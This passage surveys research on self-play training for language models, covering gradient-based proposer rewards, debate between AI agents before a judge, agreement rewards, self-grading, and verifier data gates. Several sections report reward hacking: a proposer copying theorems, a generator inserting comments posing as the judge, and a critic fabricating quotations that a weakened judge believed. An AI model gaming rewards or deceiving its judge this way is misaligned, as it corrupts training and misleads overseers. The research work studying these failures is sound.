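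OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% across six benchmarks. The average fell to 76.7% when Jiang and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of 1 for a correct problem and 0 for anything else, and to 75.1% when they didn't train the proposer at all. Most of the benefit of training the proposer therefore came from the more detailed reward. Jiang and colleagues also report that this reward did better than one based on the solve rate, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the solve rate added almost nothing to a reward for valid bugs. But the structure score depends on the designers knowing what makes an optimisation problem instructive, and they would have to work that out again for a different subject.

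### Rewarding the direction of learning

A more direct approach is to reward a problem for how much it helps the solver. SOAR (Sundaram et al., 2026) trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, tests the copy on a separate set, and rewards the proposer by the improvement in the copy's score. This measures how useful the group is, but it takes many extra training runs and gives every problem in the group the same reward.

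*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement without training a copy, using gradients that the learning algorithm already calculates during training. The gradient for a worked solution is a list of numbers, one per model parameter. Each number shows how the model's error on that solution would change if that parameter increased slightly, so moving all the parameters a little in the direction opposite to the gradient reduces the error.

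The researchers calculate one gradient, g, for a correct solution to the new problem, and another, g_ref, for correct solutions to a set of reference problems that represent what they want the solver to learn. If the solver takes a small step of size η to reduce its error on the new problem, its error on the reference problems falls by approximately:

η × (g · g_ref)

Here g · g_ref is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It is positive if practising the new problem should also help with the reference problems, and negative if it should make the solver worse at them. But it can also grow just because the numbers in g are large. The proposer's reward therefore divides by the lengths of both lists, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

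reward = (g · g_ref) / (|g| × |g_ref|)

A model with only two parameters shows the difference. Say the reference gradient is (1, 0):

| Gradient for the new problem | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | −3 | −1 |

The inner product is highest for the second problem, although that problem mostly affects a parameter that doesn't matter for the reference set. The cosine is highest for the first problem, whose effect is in exactly the right direction. In a single pair of runs, rewarding the cosine gave final results 2.3 points better in coding and 3.0 points better in mathematics than rewarding the inner product.

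The main experiment used Absolute Zero's Python problems and a 7-billion-parameter model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never saw. As in Absolute Zero, only problems that the solver got right in some attempts but not all could earn the reward. The results below are averages over the last quarter of training:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
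| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| 1 − s | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Cosine | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The solver scored 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 higher in mathematics with the cosine reward than with 1 − s. The mathematics gain is less certain, because results with the cosine reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three runs. The solver practised only on code, but the gain in mathematics is less surprising because the reward favoured code that should help with mathematics.

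Calculating the gradients also slows each step, so the comparison gives the cosine reward more computing time. With equal time, its lead was about 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics at the last point where both could be compared. In mathematics, the reward 1 − s did no better than giving the proposer no reward, though the researchers ran the no-reward version only once.

The researchers then tried theorem proving, using Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. They had no separate reference set this time, so they gave the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, asked for a related one, and used the gradient of the first theorem's proof as the reference. The proposer therefore had access to the problem that defined its reward. A copy of that theorem has nearly the same proof, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and their cosine is close to 1.

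At round 39, 77.5% of the theorems that qualified for a reward were exact copies of ones the proposer had seen, apart from the names of variables and theorems. By round 75, 96% were near-copies. With the reward 1 − s, the proposer made almost no copies. The copying was reward hacking, even though the reward was supposed to measure learning directly. The reward's formula wasn't at fault in the coding experiment, where the proposer couldn't see the reference problems.

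To stop the copying, the researchers multiplied the cosine by a measure of novelty:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J, the overlap between the two theorems, is the number of distinct symbols and words they share divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and a reward of 0. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 has a reward of 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.3 has a reward of 0.28.

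From round 60 on, copies made up less than 0.5% of the theorems. But novelty alone wasn't a good reward. Over most of the first 115 rounds, a proposer rewarded only with 1 − J led to an average of 7.9 fewer proved theorems than one rewarded with 1 − s. Rewarding the cosine alone led to 3.1 more, despite the copying, and rewarding the cosine and 1 − J together led to 13.6 more.

With the combined reward, the solver proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as it did in 150 rounds with 1 − s, and used 40% less computing time. After 150 rounds, it had proved only slightly more theorems with the combined reward (2,031) than with 1 − s (2,010), in one run of each. *CompassPlay* therefore gives better evidence that the combined reward speeds up learning than that it lets the solver prove theorems it otherwise couldn't.

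## Deciding which answers are right, 2018 to 2026

Anyone who knows the rules of Go can count the points at the end of a game and name the winner, even if they couldn't have found any of the moves. Most questions people ask language models have no such rules for deciding which answer is better. To reward the better of two answers to a legal question, self-play needs a person or another model to judge them, and training will favour whatever that judge accepts.

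### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a form of self-play for questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training pushes each agent to increase its chance of winning. Only one can win, so the game is zero-sum.

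AlphaZero fits this description if the rules of Go replace the human. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and see which one wins.

The case for honesty starts from the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, an agent that lies will lose to an opponent that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues therefore hoped that at every equilibrium both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. The agents choose their own answers and may give the same one, so neither ever has to defend a falsehood.

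One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how a weak judge could catch a lie. Suppose an agent claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The rules require it to split its total between the numbers up to 50 and the rest. The true counts are 15 and 10, so the agent has to inflate one of them, and it claims 16 and 10. Its opponent points to the first half, and the agent has to split that too. Eventually it has to claim that a particular number, such as 21, is prime. The judge only has to check that the totals add up and that 21 is divisible by 3. Narrowing a hundred numbers down to one takes at most seven splits, and narrowing down a billion takes at most thirty.

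More generally, let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with the first agent on question q after hearing its statement x and the reply y. With perfect play, the first agent wins if:

there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y

Each further statement in a debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the kind of question the debate can settle. Irving and colleagues show that long enough debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and that the judge needs only quick calculations. Without a debate, such a judge can handle only problems whose answers are quick to check.

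This result assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Then two agents, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest agent for 88.9% of images. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%.

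The experiment shows that an argument between opponents can help a weak judge. It doesn't show that training makes agents honest, because the researchers decided which agent would lie and both agents chose their pixels by search instead of learning. The agents also couldn't lie about the pixels.

### What debate needs from its judge

At equilibrium, each agent says whatever is most likely to convince the judge. Debate therefore favours the truth only if the judge changes sides after hearing a sound refutation. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already agree with its conclusion. A debate follows a single line of argument, so a judge who wrongly rejects one true premise may let the lying agent win.

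In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured how far debate overcomes judges' mistaken beliefs. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

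In debates, the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and took questions from the judge, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so a reward based on these verdicts would still be very noisy.

Language models weaker than the debaters had mixed results as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why the results vary. On code and logic problems, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony.

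### Training the debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates, which nobody had done in the experiments above. The debaters could read a short story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, whether or not that side was right.

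Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. To find out why debate helped, the researchers compared it with three arrangements in which the debaters never saw each other's arguments:

| What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side only | 68% |
| Each side separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Both sides together, but neither responds to the other | 75% |
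| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers. Refutation, which is central to the 2018 argument, seems to have mattered little. Debates in which the debaters couldn't reply to each other did as well as debates in which they could. Still, the trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as they had before training, while models trained to argue without an opponent quoted less.

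The strongest recent evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used difficult mathematics problems with known answers, but kept those answers out of the debate training. One model learned both to write solutions, as the generator, and to argue that they were wrong, as the critic. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

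For comparison, the researchers trained a generator with the same judge but no critic. The generator's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to add comments about its own solution, written as if it were the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

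| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. Its accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a designer without the answers can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Accuracy can mislead because, if three-quarters of the solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time but cannot tell right solutions from wrong ones. The correlation fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate. Some of this stability may reflect slower training,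 because the debating model learned at a quarter of the usual rate and only about half of each batch went to solutions.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem. The researchers stopped this by penalising criticisms over a limit of up to 150 words. They think that debate training without such restrictions probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected them.

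When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic made up quotations from the generator's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though it had given no advantage with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made a model better at mathematics while the critic increasingly deceived the judge.

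All of this concerns mathematics, where the researchers could check the judge against known answers. Debate is harder to use on questions without known answers, where a persuasive falsehood may be much more difficult to spot.

### Paying for agreement

A model can also do without a judge and compare its answers with one another. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested a reward of this kind. The solver answers the same problem 16 times, and each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that match it, including itself. If k answers match:

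reward = k/16

Suppose 12 of 16 answers contain the same error and the other four are correct and match. Each wrong answer earns 12/16 = 0.75, and each correct one earns 4/16 = 0.25. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the group's average of 0.625. The wrong answers score above the average, so training makes the error more common. Once all 16 answers contain the error, each earns 1, which equals the average, and learning stops. Samuel's program could similarly pass its own test by giving every position the same value.

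A model that is usually wrong can still learn from agreement if its errors are scattered. Suppose only three of 16 answers are correct, but the 13 wrong ones are all different. Each correct answer earns a reward of 3/16, or about 0.19, and each wrong one earns 1/16, or about 0.06. The reward strengthens the most common answer, so whether training helps depends on whether that answer is right.

### Answers that only look right

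In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a different form of self-grading, in which a model scores its answers one at a time. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions, then judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the official solution. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The process ran twice.

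On 1,319 new questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed at about 0.20.

The judge's pass rate is:

pass rate = share right × acceptance of right answers + share wrong × acceptance of wrong answers

Before training, 20.9% of the model's answers were correct. The judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, or 71.6% of all answers, so training could reinforce many mistakes. After training, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers in the run that Zhou examined most closely.

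To check that the reward was the cause, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the official answer. The judge's scores barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

Other models made the same errors when they judged the answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
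| Gemma, 12 billion parameters | 76% | 92% |
| A larger version of the model, 14 billion parameters | 57% | 77% |
| The model, Llama and Gemma, if all three agree | 44% | 55% |

According to Zhou, all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Requiring three of them to agree makes the test stricter, but an answer that looks plausible enough will still pass. When Zhou used such a panel as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. For a fourth judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

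Accuracy was low partly because Zhou told the model to answer without first reasoning step by step, so that it would make enough mistakes to study. The judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a weak model's scores can be inflated much more. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on a related set of questions was about 84% before training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy afterwards was only 0.09. On a set of factual questions that the model mostly got right, the judge's scores weren't inflated at all.

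Zhou also found the problem outside this setting, though not in every run:

- With Gemma as both writer and judge, three of five training runs inflated the scores and two didn't.
- On programming problems, a small model chose the best of 16 programs it had written. The share of its choices that it accepted was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests.
- On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, a different model that chose among 16 of its own answers overrated its choices by 35 points.

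### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer for itself, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a 128-question sample. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, it accepted only 1.2%, even though the shown answer was visible throughout.

Zhou concludes that the answer on display had been influencing the judge's calculation. If the judge's answer is truly independent, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So:

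share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of these problems, so the figure could have been at most 7% if the judge had solved them independently. It was 71.9%, so the judge can't have been working independently.

Zhou then hid the answer completely, had the judge solve each problem, and rewarded only matching answers. Across three runs, this method accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test sample, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

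Having the judge write its own solution first also requires a judge that can solve the problems. In the programming test, this helped an 8-billion-parameter judge, whose overrating fell from 38 points to 23, but it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse because most of its own programs were wrong. In the mathematics experiments, the judge could solve nearly all the problems because it was allowed to reason and the writer wasn't. A model learning at the limit of its ability has no such advantage when it judges its own answers, and it may repeat the mistakes it made when writing them. The method also needs answers that can match exactly, which rules out most essays and advice.

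### Programs that come with a proof

Some tasks have a verifier, a program that tests answers independently of the agents, which avoids these problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used Verus, a verifier for programs written in the Rust language.

The proposer writes a specification, a precise statement of which inputs a program must handle and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Verus accepts the program only if the proof covers every permitted input. Ordinary tests try only a handful, so a faulty program can pass them.

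Verus can still reject a correct program because it can't complete the proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver only on solutions that Verus accepted and didn't penalise it for the rest. They didn't train the proposer. They gave it examples labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to the solver's recent solve rate, and asked it to write a new specification at a requested level.

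The 3-billion-parameter solver passed 65.6% of the problems in its starting collection with one attempt each, compared with 34.5% for a model that practised only on the original problems. The solver had trained on the collection's specifications, but never on human-written solutions. On a separate collection, it passed 25.3%, compared with 11.0% for the other model.

Wilf and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. These averages cover three collections and give the solver one, five or ten attempts:

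| Version | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 43.3% |
| Without difficulty labels | 40.9% |
| With the same examples in every round | 38.7% |
| Trained on all solutions, right or wrong | 27.9% |

Checking solutions mattered much more than adjusting difficulty. Without the check, single-attempt success on the starting collection fell to 31.8%, so self-play did no better than training on the original problems with verified solutions.

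A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Verus would accept that program, and the solver would train on it.

### With and without a data gate

In that method, the same check decides both whether an answer was right and whether the solver trains on it. Pu and colleagues separated checks on the answer from checks on the problem. Their proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the solver has to predict what the program prints. They varied three things:

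- **The data gate**, a filter that decides which generated problems may be used for training. When it was on, it admitted a program only if it ran successfully twice and gave the same output both times. When it was off, it admitted anything in a readable format.
- **The solver's reward**, which was either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other answers.
- **The proposer's information.** Its reward was always the share of the solver's attempts that failed. An informed proposer's reward used the real output to decide this, and an uninformed one's used the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

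They also ran every combination on a much simpler language with 15 operations, whose expressions always produce a single whole number. The solver's accuracy started at about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simple language.

| Data gate | Proposer | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Informed | Correct output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Informed | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
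| On | Uninformed | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Informed | Correct output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Uninformed | Correct output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Informed | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Uninformed | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate improved greatly, and every run without it fell almost to zero.

Without the gate, the solvers rewarded for agreement soon agreed on wrong answers. Within about 200 training steps, they earned nearly the maximum reward while getting almost nothing right. With the gate, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as checking the answers. The scattered errors in the earlier example suggest that this may be because correct answers match when a program has one definite output.

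The solvers with checked rewards failed for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for instance because Python may print the items of a set in a different order. Rewarding the solver for matching such an output gives it very little information. This doesn't fully explain the collapse, though, because an uninformative reward might have been expected to leave the solver's accuracy near 0.14.

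In the simple language, where an expression can't have two possible outputs, the solvers with checked rewards stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, while those with agreement rewards still got much worse. Pu and colleagues conclude that unclear outputs caused the first kind of failure and the agreement reward caused the second.

### Why a better-informed proposer did harm

In Python, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement among its answers, the solver collapsed sooner when the proposer knew the real outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that an informed proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver's answers to converge. The solver's reward doesn't depend on whether those answers are correct, so cleaner programs only speed up the agreement.

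This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems. The proposer's reward may also have contributed. If 12 of 16 answers to a problem share an error, an informed proposer earns about 0.75, compared with 0.25 if 12 are correct. It therefore learns to write problems that the solver gets wrong, which are the ones where agreement strengthens an error. An uninformed proposer can earn the same reward by presenting a false output as correct, even if the solver is right.

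That can't be the whole explanation either, because the same two rewards led to an accuracy of 0.67 with the gate on. The harm also didn't clearly appear in the simple language, where the run with the informed proposer ended at 0.38 and the run with the uninformed one at 0.18.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues report that a strict gate, which kept out every program that failed a check, kept training stable with every reward they tried. In Python, no reward kept training stable without the gate. They also tested gates that let in a fixed share of the failing programs, using an uninformed proposer and a reward for agreement. Accuracy was 0.674 when no failing programs got in, 0.668 when 5% did, 0.651 at 20%, and 0.004 at 40%.

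Warning signs appeared earlier on the training problems, where a 5% leak had already widened the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44. In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. Oddly, this late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, so the exact thresholds may not be reliable, but none of these tests supported loosening the gate.

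The claim that stability depends on the gate rather than the reward is too broad. Zhou's questions all came from a standard collection with known answers, so even a perfect gate would have admitted them, yet the model still learned to produce wrong answers that its judge accepted. Kenton and colleagues also used valid mathematics problems, and their generator's accuracy fell when it trained with the judge alone. A strict gate was enough to keep training stable with the two solver rewards Pu and colleagues tested, but neither used a judge's opinion of a single answer.

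The paper's own results in the simple language also show that the reward matters. With the gate off, the solvers with checked rewards ended at 0.50 and 0.58, and those with agreement rewards at 0.38 and 0.18. The gate's benefit is harder to see in these results. The test had 150 problems, so chance could easily move a score by 4 percentage points, and the 0.58 without the gate is hardly different from the 0.60 to 0.63 with it.

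The difference between gate and reward also depends partly on how the check is programmed. Suppose a designer lets every problem in but gives all 16 answers a reward of zero whenever the program fails the check. Because the rewards are equal, the solver learns almost nothing from that problem, just as if the gate had kept it out. Pu and colleagues' finding that no reward was sufficient therefore applies only to rewards that ignore whether the problem is valid. The gate and the reward are both part of the success measure, and the experiment shows that this measure has to check the problem as well as the answer.

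A valid problem isn't necessarily useful. A program that always prints 1 runs without errors and gives the same output twice, just as a convoluted theorem can satisfy a proof checker. Even with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training pool late in the run, mainly because few were at a suitable difficulty for the solver. With checked rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems kept coming, then more slowly from old ones until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Letting in more invalid programs didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside the system.
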